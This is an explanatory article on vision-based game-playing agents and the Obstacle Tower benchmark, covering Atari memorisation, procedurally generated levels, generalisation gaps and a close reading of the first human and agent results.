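# Pixels-to-control agents: what a benchmark combining vision, control, planning and generalisation can and cannot measure

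## What a pixels-to-control agent is and how it is tested

A pixels-to-control agent is a computer program that receives the picture on a screen and responds with an action, such as a step forward or a button press. It gets no list of the objects in the scene or their positions. Researchers mostly test these agents in video games, which run fast and keep score, and compare them on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with a standard way of scoring.

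According to *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), many older game benchmarks gave the program a processed description of the game, or a fast simulator in which it could try out moves in advance. Deep neural networks, which can handle inputs as large as a screen image, made it practical to do without that help. Juliani and colleagues built the Obstacle Tower benchmark for agents that work without it. The benchmark is a three-dimensional game in which a character climbs a tower floor by floor. It is a combined benchmark, in which one task requires several abilities at once and the result is usually a single score.

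### One step of the loop

Obstacle Tower draws the scene from behind the character as a colour image of 168 by 168 pixels, which researchers can shrink to 84 by 84. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the smaller image reaches the agent as 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers. The agent also receives the number of keys the character holds and the time left.

The agent then picks an action by combining four choices: move forward, backward or neither; move left, right or neither; turn the camera one way, the other way or not at all; and jump or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible actions. The policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, assigns a probability to each, and the agent chooses according to those probabilities. The game runs for five steps of its physics simulation, then returns a new image and a reward, which is 1 if the character has just completed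 a floor and 0 otherwise. (Another setting also adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key.) This loop repeats until the character hits a hazard such as a pit or an enemy, runs out of time, or reaches the top of the tower. One such playthrough is called an episode.

A single image of a moving platform does not show which way it is going. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual remedy, frame stacking, which gives the agent the last few images along with the newest so that it can detect motion. The agent needs some longer memory to recall a locked door that the character passed three rooms ago, because a few stacked frames do not go back that far.

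### Learning from reward

Most agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with only the reward as a guide. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) sets out the usual formal goal, which is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. Here R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

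The agent must also come across rewards before it can learn from them. A common method is to take a random action occasionally, which works badly in games that give no reward until the player has made a long series of correct moves.

Two standard algorithms appear throughout the literature on Obstacle Tower:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, alternates between collecting play with the current policy and adjusting that policy, with a clip that takes away the incentive to move far from the old one in a single round.
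- Rainbow, from Hessel and colleagues, combines six published improvements to DQN, an earlier algorithm that learns from a store of past play to estimate how much future reward each action will bring.

Both need a lot of practice. The usual training budget on Atari games is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play according to Machado and colleagues.

### Atari and the trouble with memorised play

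*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the benchmark of the same name, which was the dominant test before Obstacle Tower. It runs games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, in the loop described above. The image is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the joystick and its button allow 18 actions, and the reward is typically the change in the game's score since the last frame.

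Bellemare and colleagues liked these games partly because other people had designed them, so researchers could not tailor the test to their own methods. They also tuned their methods on five games and reported results on 50 others, which is a good guard against methods that work only on the games used for tuning. But for each of those 50 games, the agent still trained on the same game it was scored on.

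That mattered because the console had no source of randomness. Every game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. Unity, which developed Obstacle Tower, pointed out that a player could memorise a series of button presses and solve such games "blindfolded". Researchers call this open-loop play because the actions follow a fixed script whatever is on the screen, whereas in closed-loop play each action depends on what the player observes.

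Some of the researchers behind the Atari platform had written a program, the Brute, to exploit this weakness. The Brute keeps a tree of the sequences of play it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It has no general way to recognise an enemy, but in an early comparison it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

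Machado and colleagues answered with sticky actions. At every frame there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the player's previous action in place of the new one. A memorised script soon falls out of step, while a player who responds to the screen can correct. They ran the Brute and DQN on five games with and without the change, for 50 million frames each, and averaged the last 100 episodes:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
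|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the original Asterix, the Brute scored almost twice as much as DQN by replaying a fixed sequence of actions. Nobody could have known this from the two scores alone, so the researchers had to alter the game to find out. The alteration was fair because it hardly affected the score of DQN, which does respond to the screen.

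### Seeds and unseen levels

Sticky actions add randomness to the agent's actions but don't change the level. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, called them a superficial fix because the agent still meets nearly identical situations and may have learned little beyond them.

The alternative is procedural generation, in which an algorithm builds the levels. A designer writes the rules, such as that the player must be able to reach the key without passing through the locked door, and the program generates a level that follows them from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and a new seed gives a new one. Researchers also use "seed" for the number that fixes the randomness in one training or test run, so "five seeds" can mean five levels or five repetitions.

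Seeds make it easy to train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply, and then tested all of them on new levels without further learning. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the score on training levels minus the score on unseen ones. An agent that reached the coin in 95% of its training levels and 70% of new ones, for example, would have a gap of 25 points. The gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000.

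In the CoinRun experiments, making the agent's actions more random during training improved its results on new levels by more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting. Random disturbance can therefore be useful in training, even if it is a weak way to test an agent.

The 2019 study extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. The recommended training set was 500 levels per game, but agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. One experiment imitated Atari by training agents on levels in a fixed order, with each success leading to the next level. The agents got through the first several levels competently in most games. When the experimenters shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

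A small gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels does not always mean that an agent generalises well, because an agent that plays badly everywhere has a small gap too. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in some of the 16 games. The unseen levels also come from the same generator as the training levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) found that training on generated levels helped agents with new generated levels in some games, but that success on levels designed by people depended heavily on how the generator worked.

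### Models that come to the game already trained

The agents described so far each learn one game from scratch. A vision-language model (VLM), a general model trained on images and text, can instead play a game from screenshots without any practice on it. It needs a harness, the software around it that supplies prompts, memory, tools and action formats during a test.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) ran models this way on 20 Atari games. At each turn, the harness assembles the rules of the game, a few short clips of recent play and the current image. The model writes a brief thought and a list of one to ten actions. The harness carries out the actions, records what happened and builds the next prompt. The game pauses while the model computes, so slow models are not penalised. Details like these affect the score. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, averaged 4.6 points on Breakout when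 it had to choose one action at a time and 3.7 when it could choose up to ten.

For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could also obtain agents that other researchers had trained on that one game with a variant of PPO. These specialists ranked first on 14 of the 16. The VLMs in the comparison, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were no longer the newest, so the margin may since have shrunk. The test also ran without sticky actions, so some of the specialists' lead may come from memorisation.

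Some agents fall in between. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) contrasts Cradle, which works from screenshots and uses general models without further training, with Lumine and SIMA 2, whose developers trained a general model further to act in games. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, the developers of Lumine's successor trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, and it finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large modern game, using only the screen as input.

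Memorisation is harder to rule out when a general model plays a famous game than when an agent plays CoinRun. A CoinRun experimenter knows exactly which levels the agent has met before, but nobody outside the company that trained a general model can be sure what it has already seen of the game. Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had completed *Pokémon FireRed* with a "minimal, vision-only harness". In *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze accepted the result but doubted that eyesight was the main reason for it. *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze's follow-up, reported that the model had written down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game first showed it. The name probably came from the many FireRed walkthroughs in the model's training text.

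### Four abilities and one number

Juliani and colleagues name four kinds of difficulty in Obstacle Tower, which they call axes.

Vision means picking out the facts in an image that matter for acting. An agent with good vision that has seen a door in daylight should recognise another door in dim orange light, as a person would.

Control means making the right movement at the right moment, such as jumping over a pit without taking off too early or too late, or pushing a block onto its target without knocking it into a corner.

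Planning means choosing actions for their later effects. For example, a character may have to fetch a key from a distant room to open a door on the way to the exit, and the trip uses up some of the time limit.

Generalisation means doing well in versions of the task that the agent did not train on. It differs in kind from vision, control and planning, and Juliani and colleagues discuss it in combination with each of them. New textures and lighting test whether vision generalises, new room layouts test whether control does, and new floor plans test whether planning does.

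These abilities are hard to separate during play. An agent may fall into a pit because it misjudged where the edge was, or because it saw the edge correctly but jumped too late. An agent that walks past a key may not have recognised it, or may not know that it will need one.

An agent that completes seven floors of the tower scores 7. In the first experiment, a Rainbow agent averaged this score on the one tower it had practised on. An agent with this score may have seen and moved well but stopped at the first floor that required planning. It may have planned sensibly but mistimed a jump on the eighth floor, or it may have repeated a route it had memorised. The score is the same in each case. Whether a score measures the ability its makers say it measures is a question of what psychologists call construct validity. For a combined benchmark, this question applies separately to vision, control,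 planning and generalisation.

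## Obstacle Tower and the case for combining difficulties

Juliani and colleagues thought that each of the game benchmarks available in 2018 left something out. VizDoom put the agent in a three-dimensional world, but its maps were always the same. CoinRun generated new levels, but they were two-dimensional and had simple routes. Based on Obstacle Tower's design, Juliani and colleagues described it as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first benchmark which combines all such axes of complexity", and wrote that solving it "would imply a major advancement in reinforcement learning".

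### The rules of the climb

The full tower has 100 floors, although the first release had only 25. The character starts on floor zero and can only go up. The whole climb is one episode, so an agent that falls into a pit on floor 12 starts again from the bottom.

The agent has limited time, which it can extend by finishing floors and collecting time orbs in the rooms. An agent that ignores the orbs may run out of time, and one that chases every orb may use more time than it gains.

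*PPO Dash* (Booth, 2019), a report on one contestant's agent, describes a "retro mode" that draws the time left and the number of keys into the top few lines of the image instead of supplying them as separate numbers. This lets older algorithms that accept only images play the game, but it covers part of the view.

Even with the optional reward of 0.1 for each key, door and puzzle, Juliani and colleagues expected rewards to often be as rare as in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for giving very few. They encouraged researchers to add their own reward signals, such as a curiosity bonus.

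### How the generator builds a floor

The generator first decides what the player must do on a floor, then arranges the rooms, and then fills them.

The plan of what to do is called the mission graph, a diagram in which each node is a room and each link is a way through. It starts as two linked rooms, the start and the exit. The program then applies rules that insert further rooms. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, in *The Obstacle Tower*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, explain that there are eight rules and that each room carries an access level, the minimum number of locks or puzzles that the player must pass to get there. A floor might grow like this:

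1. The start and the exit both have access level 0.
2. The rule AddKeyLock inserts a room with a key at level 0 and a locked room at level 1, and raises the exit to level 1.
3. The rule AddNormalKey puts an ordinary room in front of the key, which makes the trip to fetch it longer.
4. The rule AddPuzzle inserts a puzzle room after the locked room and raises the exit to level 2.

The player now has to fetch the key, open the door and solve the puzzle, in that order. The key always has a lower access level than the room it opens, so it cannot end up behind its own door. A "recipe" sets which rules the program applies and in what order, but the number of times it repeats each rule is partly random. The recipes for higher groups of floors produce more complicated graphs.

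Next, the program places the rooms on a square grid. Each new room must touch an already placed room with the same access level, and the program walls off any other connection. Sometimes it has to add an extra connecting room, for example so that a player can get back after going through a one-way door. If the rooms do not fit, it starts again.

Finally, the program fills each room from a template, a small grid of three by three, four by four or five by five squares. In the Obstacle Tower documentation's example of a room with a key, "GK" marks a piece of floor with a key on it, and "Go" marks a piece of floor with a 50% chance of a time orb. A template with four "Go" squares can therefore produce 2⁴ = 16 different rooms. Other codes stand for moving platforms, spinning hazards, and robots that stand still, patrol or chase the player.

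The program chooses the floor's look separately. It picks one of five visual themes (Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern and Future), which sets the textures and shapes, and then picks the direction, strength and colour of the light.

### Where new demands enter

Floor zero is a single room with an entrance and an exit. According to *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), floors 0 to 4 have no special puzzles, keys and locked doors begin at floor 5, and a block puzzle like those in the game Sokoban begins at floor 10. The player has to push a block onto a target, and stepping on a panel in the floor returns the block to its starting place. Contestants found the panel's position in the first release unintuitive, and in version 2.0 Unity moved it away from the block and the target so that agents would be less likely to step on it by accident. Before that change, an agent that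 understood the puzzle could still have failed it because of poor movement control.

Pits may come later still. One contestant, replying to karolisram in *Human Performance*, a thread on the contest's forum, wrote that holes first appear at level 15 and that holding down the forward key is enough before then. This is one player's impression, and it ignores the keys and block puzzles, but it suggests that the lower floors require little skill at control. The floors that Unity added in version 2.0 have enemies, larger rooms with more jumping, floor plans that loop back on themselves, and television sets that serve only to distract.

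A new visual theme also becomes available every tenth floor, so an agent that reaches floor 10 for the first time may face its first block puzzle and unfamiliar textures together. If it gets no further, we can't tell from the floor number which of them stopped it.

### What each axis requires

Juliani and colleagues predicted that the detailed textures, complex shapes and changing light would require much larger neural networks than the small ones researchers used for Atari.

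Control in the tower is harder than the 54 available actions suggest. The positions and speeds of the character, platforms and blocks vary continuously, so the agent almost never faces exactly the same situation twice. Juliani and colleagues thought that an agent able to predict the results of its own movements would have an advantage.

Obstacle Tower requires planning mostly because keys are placed away from their doors. The workshop paper suggests splitting the agent into two parts, one to plan the route across the floor and one to get the character through each room. This proposal treats planning and control as different jobs, although the benchmark's score does not distinguish them.

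Generalisation applies to each of the other three abilities, as the paper's subtitle indicates: "A Generalization Challenge in Vision, Control, and Planning". The workshop version also gave generalisation a passage of its own. The conference version dropped that passage and kept only the pairings, though it still counts four axes. Juliani and colleagues expected agents to have trouble with each pairing:

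- **Vision:** earlier research had found that even slight changes to the image could badly damage an agent's play.
- **Control:** room layouts differ from tower to tower, and some platforms and enemies move unpredictably. Juliani and colleagues expected this to defeat the Brute, which replays memorised sequences, and Go-Explore, a search method that also takes advantage of a game that never changes.
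- **Planning:** a route that works on one floor is useless on the next. Methods that must first explore a floor at great length are unlikely to cope with a new one.

Generalisation is also easier to isolate than vision. An experimenter can swap familiar towers for new ones, but cannot remove vision in the same way because the ordinary game always requires it.

### Three ways to score an agent

Juliani and colleagues proposed three evaluation schemes and recommended weak and strong generalisation over the one with a fixed tower.

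| Scheme | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | One fixed tower | The same tower, with five random seeds for the agent |
| Weak generalisation | 100 towers | Five new towers, five times each, with different random seeds for the agent |
| Strong generalisation | 100 towers, without one of the themes | Five new towers in the missing theme, five times each |

In their own experiment, they trained agents on the Ancient and Moorish themes and kept Industrial for the strong test.

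A hundred towers contain 2,500 floors if each has 25, and 10,000 if each has 100. But an agent that starts at the bottom and never gets beyond floor 4 practises on only the simplest 500. The variety an agent gets in training therefore depends on how well it already plays, unless the researcher starts it on a higher floor, which the software allows.

The schemes also differ in how clearly they identify a weakness. Moving from weak to strong generalisation changes only the theme, so a drop in score between them is good evidence that the agent's vision does not transfer. Moving from one fixed tower to new ones changes the floor plans, rooms and lighting all at once, so a drop there could come from any of them. Version 2.0 allowed finer comparisons by letting researchers set the lighting, theme, floor layout and room contents separately.

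Unity's public contest tested only weak generalisation, with new towers but no new visual theme. Unity explained in *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* that its own agents had performed "catastrophically" when the theme was new, although it thought strong generalisation might be the better measure of progress. The contest results therefore provide little evidence of how well agents handle an unfamiliar look.

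### Why put everything in one task?

In most of the things people do, abilities depend on one another. Suppose an agent can find the shortest route to a key, but the route crosses a moving platform that the agent misses half the time. The best plan for this agent is a longer, safer route, so to plan well it must account for how reliably it can control its jumps. A planning test on a diagram of the floor would not reveal this, and neither would a jumping test in a single room. When Unity (2019) announced the contest, it described vision, control, planning and generalisation as abilities "that have yet to be fully tested together".

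Juliani and colleagues expected that the improvements needed for Obstacle Tower would also help in areas such as robotic navigation, but they gave no experiment to support this. The tower combines vision, control, planning and generalisation in one particular way, with keys, blocks and a time limit, and an agent could become good at that combination without becoming good at others.

Combining difficulties can also guard against shortcuts. The workshop paper recounts how learning agents struggled for years with Montezuma's Revenge because its rewards were rare and the player saw only part of the map. In 2018 Go-Explore solved the whole game, but because the game never varied, this did not require an agent that could handle a different map. In Obstacle Tower, a method that finds a good path through one tower still has to cope with the next.

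The protection comes from the generated levels, though, and a benchmark can have those without combining other difficulties, as Procgen's 16 games do. A combined task can also have shortcuts of its own. Unity reported that it learned of some of the bugs it fixed in version 2.0 of Obstacle Tower only because agents found them while trying to raise their scores.

A hard task that combines several difficulties also stays useful as a benchmark for longer. When Unity announced the contest's winners in August 2019, the best agent had averaged nearly 20 floors, and the company pointed out that 80% of the tower was still unsolved. The same scale could rank the weak agents of early 2019 and much stronger ones later, but only if they reached different floors. If most agents stop at the same puzzle, the 80 floors above don't show how they differ.

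The most interesting argument for combining difficulties is that some needs appear only in combination. The usual example is memory, which is not one of the four axes. An agent can recognise a door or walk through it without remembering anything. But on a floor with several rooms, a locked door and a key somewhere else, an agent that forgets where the door was may wander until its time runs out. The agents that Juliani and colleagues trained on 100 towers could not get past the locked doors of floor 5, and they suggested lack of long-term memory as a possible cause. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, whose agent used a network that keeps nothing from one step to the next, also traced failures to missing short-term memory.

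Booth's results cast doubt on this explanation for floor 5. Booth first trained an agent without recurrent memory, the part of a network that carries information from step to step. This agent averaged 9.2 floors on towers it had not trained on, so it had learned to get through locked doors. However, it was told how many keys it held, so it had less to remember. With recurrent memory added, the average rose to 10.

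That is a small gain, and Booth completed only two full training runs, so it may be chance. But the test could not have shown a much larger gain from memory on later floors, because the agent with memory could not complete floor 10, where the block puzzles begin, and its average of 10 had no spread.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) also makes a practical argument for combining difficulties, though for a different game. If each environment tests one narrow task, a researcher who wants a broad picture needs a separate training run in each, whereas an environment that tests many abilities needs only one. Training in Obstacle Tower was slow enough for this to matter, since Booth's 200 million steps took about 140 hours on a desktop computer, or roughly 400 steps a second.

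### Separate tasks for separate abilities

The opposite approach gives each ability a separate task. *Megaverse* (Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fast simulator and Megaverse-8, a set of eight three-dimensional tasks that run in it. The agent sees an image of 128 by 72 pixels, and each episode has a newly generated layout. Agents trained with a version of PPO for two billion steps on each task, with three random seeds, made reasonable progress on four of the eight.

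| Task | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HexExplore | Find an object in a maze | Progress |
| Collect | Gather green objects and avoid red ones on hilly ground | Progress |
| ObstaclesEasy | Cross a short course, using boxes as bridges and stairs | Progress |
| TowerBuilding | Stack boxes as high as possible | Structures up to ten levels high |
| Sokoban | Push four boxes onto targets, where some moves cannot be undone | Pushed boxes to nearby targets, which solved only some puzzles |
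| Rearrange | Copy an arrangement of coloured objects | Shuffled objects at random and ignored the model |
| HexMemory | Remember an object seen at the start and collect its copies | Failed |
| ObstaclesHard | Cross a longer course with harder obstacles | Failed |

Separate scores for each task are far more informative than one number. The agents could navigate and stack boxes but could not plan a long sequence of pushes or remember an object for long. An agent that failed at Sokoban could still be tested on TowerBuilding, whereas an agent that cannot solve a block puzzle in Obstacle Tower never reaches the floors above.

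The simulator's speed also weakens the argument about computing time. On a computer with one graphics card, Petrenko and colleagues measured about 42,700 training steps a second. At that speed, two billion steps take about 13 hours, and all eight tasks together take less time than Booth's single agent needed in the tower. The comparison is rough because the hardware and networks were different, but the gap is about a hundredfold.

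Separate tasks do not isolate abilities completely. In HexMemory the agent still has to see, find its way through a maze and touch the right objects. Petrenko and colleagues attributed agents' failure on this task partly to memory and partly to the difficulty of linking an early observation to a much later reward. The designers kept the other demands light. For instance, surfaces have plain random colours, which makes vision much easier than in Obstacle Tower. ObstaclesHard, which they thought was perhaps the hardest task, is hard because the agent must learn several skills and combine them.

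Designers are still choosing between these approaches. *Agentick* (2026) has 37 tasks in six categories (navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalisation and multi-agent play) and reports a profile of an agent's strengths instead of a single total. Generalisation is one category, with three tasks, such as working out a new rule from a few examples. Juliani and colleagues use the same word differently, and would test whether an agent's vision, control and planning each still work when the tower changes.

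Hafner's survival game, Crafter, lies between the two designs. It has a single open world, but the score counts separate achievements, such as finding resources and making tools, so a researcher can see which of them an agent has managed after one training run. The achievements still depend on each other, because an agent that never finds the materials for a tool cannot show whether it could have made one.

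## The first experiment: people and trained agents in the tower

Juliani and colleagues published the first results for Obstacle Tower together with the benchmark. They used version 1.0, which had 25 floors, and tested people and learning agents under the three schemes: one fixed tower, new towers, and new towers in a new visual theme.

### Fifteen people with five minutes' practice

Fifteen Unity employees volunteered to play. Their first five minutes of play counted as training, and the test followed. The table gives the average number of floors they finished per attempt. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much the attempts varied around that average.

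| Scheme | Practice | Test | Best test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generalisation (one fixed tower) | 15.2 (2.9) | 15.2 (2.9) | 22 |
| Weak generalisation (new towers) | 12.3 (2.9) | 15.6 (3.5) | 21 |
| Strong generalisation (new towers, new theme) | 12.0 (6.8) | 9.3 (3.1) | 20 |

Players who practised on some towers and were then tested on new ones finished 15.6 floors, about as many as players who stayed on a single tower and 3.3 more than in their own practice. Juliani and colleagues attribute the improvement to how quickly people learn from a little experience, since the volunteers kept learning during the test. By the usual formula, the generalisation gap for people is 12.3 − 15.6 = −3.3. This can't sensibly be compared with an agent's gap, because the agents had finished training before their test began.

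It is hard to judge how good 15 floors is. On the contest's forum, karolisram reported finishing all 25 on the first try. One of the organisers replied that many of the testers played games only casually or had little experience with them, and that the team had wanted to show how quickly ordinary people learn the game. That is a reasonable aim, but fifteen volunteers from a company that makes game software are not a random sample of people.

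The tower's design may partly explain the average. If pits do first appear at floor 15, as one player in the thread believed, many people would run straight into one on a first attempt. The two averages of about 15 fit that guess, but the spread of roughly three floors either way fits it less well, because plenty of people stopped earlier or later.

In the early releases, a fault ended some attempts by dropping characters through solid floors. Contestants described it in a forum thread called *Agent dies often for no reson?*. One person's randomly moving agent fell off the map after seven seconds, and a human player often fell through between floors 18 and 25. Unity issued a fix in version 1.2, after the baseline study. The developers could not at first reproduce the fault on their own machines, so it may not have affected the published results, but nobody can rule out that it did.

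These doubts matter for anyone who wants to use 15 floors as "human level", but much less for the comparison with the agents, which were far behind. Unity wrote in *Obstacle Tower Challenge Is Live* that the best algorithms could solve only a few test floors on average and were far below the average human player even on a tower that never changed.

### Four agents

Juliani and colleagues trained agents with PPO and Rainbow, using standard public code for each. They kept that code's default settings for Atari games so that readers could compare the results with those on the Arcade Learning Environment. PPO gathered experience from 50 copies of the environment running at once, and Rainbow from one. They trained each algorithm on one tower and, separately, on 100 towers, which gave four agents.

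The workshop version of the paper, in which PPO trained for 20 million steps and Rainbow for 10 million, has these results, again in floors finished per attempt:

| Agent | Trained on | Familiar tower | New towers | New towers, new theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 tower | 5.0 (0.0) | 1.2 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.8) |
| PPO | 100 towers | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.8 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) |
| Rainbow | 1 tower | 5.0 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.8) | 0.0 (0.0) |
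| Rainbow | 100 towers | 5.0 (0.0) | 3.2 (1.1) | 1.6 (0.5) |

For the conference version, Juliani and colleagues gave both algorithms 20 million steps and the extra rewards for keys, doors and puzzles. The Rainbow agent trained on one tower now finished 7.0 floors of that tower and 1.0 floor of new ones. The Rainbow agent trained on 100 towers finished 3.4 floors of new towers and 0.8 floors when the theme was also new.

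These results show clear memorisation. An agent that finished seven floors had got through floors 5 and 6, including their locked doors. On a tower with the same rules and themes but a different seed, it typically finished only floor zero. What it had learned about keys and doors on its own tower did not help it on the new one.

Training on 100 towers instead of one raised Rainbow's result on new towers from 1.0 to 3.4 floors. But in the workshop version, the PPO agent trained on one tower did slightly better on new towers (1.2 floors) than the one trained on 100 (0.8). Juliani and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the agent with a single tower climbed further up it and so learned more that it could use elsewhere.

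That may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The recommended test has five attempts on each of five new towers. Yet all eight workshop averages on new towers are multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole numbers would be, so the repeat attempts may have added little. If so, the averages of 1.2 and 0.8 represent totals of six floors and four, and a single unlucky fall or lucky turn could account for half of the difference.

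The Rainbow agents' results on new towers are more reliable, because the differences are several times larger. The score in a new theme is less reliable. The agent trained on 100 towers scored about the same on new towers in the workshop and conference versions (3.2 and 3.4), but its score in the new theme halved, from 1.6 to 0.8. Longer training in the old themes could have made it more dependent on them, or the two figures could differ by chance. The agent did much worse in the new theme in both versions, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

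### Why a small gap can mislead

The PPO agent trained on 100 towers had the smallest generalisation gap of the four agents in the table. It scored 1.0 on a familiar tower and 0.8 on new ones, a gap of 0.2. The Rainbow agent trained on 100 towers scored 5.0 and 3.2, a gap of 1.8. Ranking the agents by gap would put PPO first, although Rainbow finished four times as many floors on new towers.

The PPO agent's score of exactly 1.0 with no spread means that it finished floor zero every time and never finished floor 1. An average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 results if an agent finishes one floor in four attempts out of five and none in the fifth, since 4/5 = 0.8 and √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. So the gap of 0.2 comes from failing to finish the lowest floor in one attempt out of five. It doesn't measure how the agent copes with the more complex floor plans higher up, because the agent never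 finished a floor above floor zero.

Taking a ratio instead of a difference doesn't help. PPO kept 80% of its score on new towers and Rainbow kept 64%, so PPO still looks better.

In the conference figures, the Rainbow agent trained on one tower had a gap of 7.0 − 1.0 = 6.0, yet it scored slightly higher on new towers than the PPO agent with the tiny gap. A large gap is good evidence that an agent relied on features specific to its training levels, but anyone comparing agents should look first at the score on unseen towers.

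### The stop at floor 5

Three of the four agents in the workshop table finished five floors of a familiar tower, with no spread, and stopped at floor 5, where the first locked doors appear. The result is easy to reproduce. Two Six Technologies' *Retrospective on the Unity Obstacle Tower Challenge* describes a contestant who ran the Rainbow setup that Unity supplied. After four days of training, the agent consistently reached level 5.

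It is much less clear why the agents stopped. Juliani and colleagues sensibly suggested a lack of long-term memory, but they did not train an agent with such a memory and compare the two. Other explanations fit the same score.

*Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* describes an agent that sometimes walked past a key directly in front of it, possibly without seeing it. The key rotates, so at some moments only its thin edge faces the camera, which may amount to very few pixels in a small image. The agent also skipped frames, so the key could have been absent from every image it received. Colour may also matter. In one hard key puzzle, which requires two jumps in a row, the agent succeeded 30% of the time in the Industrial theme, 33% in the Modern theme and never in the Ancient theme, where everything is brownish. In the standard game, the first ten floors are all Ancient.

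An agent may not explore enough to find out what keys are for. Even with the extra rewards, it earns nothing for a key until it happens to touch one. On the lower floors the key often lies on or close to the path, so an agent can pick it up without knowing that it opens the door (Booth, 2019, *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition*). The agent in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* similarly got most of its keys by wandering over all the ground it could reach until it ran into one. An agent that covers more ground will therefore pass more locked doors, whether or not it understands that keys open them.

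The number of possible actions affects how well random exploration works. When Booth rebuilt the PPO baseline, it averaged 1.21 floors over three training runs of 10 million steps. Cutting the 54 actions to eight raised the average to 4.49, whereas adding memory left it at 1.11. The memory result isn't evidence against the memory explanation, because an agent stuck on floor 1 has no locked door to remember, and Booth judged every result in this comparison inconclusive except the one for fewer actions. The comparison does show that the baseline PPO agents had a serious problem long before memory could have mattered.

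Training time is perhaps the simplest explanation. The agent in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* quickly learned to reach floor 5, made no progress for about 10,000 rounds of training, and then slowly began to improve. Each round used at least 8,192 steps of play, so the plateau lasted roughly 80 million steps or more. That is four times the total training of the agents in the conference paper, although the length of a step differed slightly between the two studies. Booth's agent without recurrent memory, which also got past floor 5, trained for 200 million steps. If training had ended after 20 million steps, either agent would probably have appeared to stall like those in the baseline study.

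Training was slow, which may be why Juliani and colleagues did not train for longer. They measured about 100 steps a second on floor zero and 81 on floor 5, counting each decision the agent makes as one step. At those speeds, a single copy of the tower needs between 55 and 68 hours to produce 20 million steps, not including the time the agent spends learning.

Memory was not necessary for passing the floors with locked doors, but it might have made passing them quicker and more reliable. The agent that passed them without memory revisited rooms it had already searched and sometimes walked back to the start of the floor.

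The same agent also repeatedly tried to get through locked doors without a key. Memory and eyesight do not explain this mistake, because the agent's input always included whether it was holding a key. The researchers guessed that this information was getting lost inside the network, where it was one of two such direct inputs alongside 3,136 numbers computed from the image. If so, the agent failed because of the network's design, not because of a weakness in vision, control, planning or generalisation.

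An agent scores 5 in all of these cases. Juliani and colleagues could have told some of them apart by changing the floor, for example by making the key lar，or by starting the agent with the key in hand. Outside researchers could not, because the original release let users set only the starting floor and the seed, according to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge Round 2 Begins Today*. By that announcement, in May 2019, the best contest agents had learned to find and use keys, so the stop at floor 5 was a limit of the early 2019 agents with those settings and that amount of training.

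### What the new theme changed

A failure of vision to generalise probably explains most of the fall in the last column of the agents' table, but people's scores fell as well. Volunteers tested on a new theme finished 9.3 floors, against 15.6 for those tested only on new towers. The workshop paper describes the first group as performing "slightly worse", which understates a drop of 40%.

The difference of 6.3 floors is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only five people took each test, it would be about three times its standard error, the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone. The practice scores also make chance a less likely explanation, because both groups finished about 12 floors in practice, then one group improved by 3.3 floors and the other got worse by 2.7.

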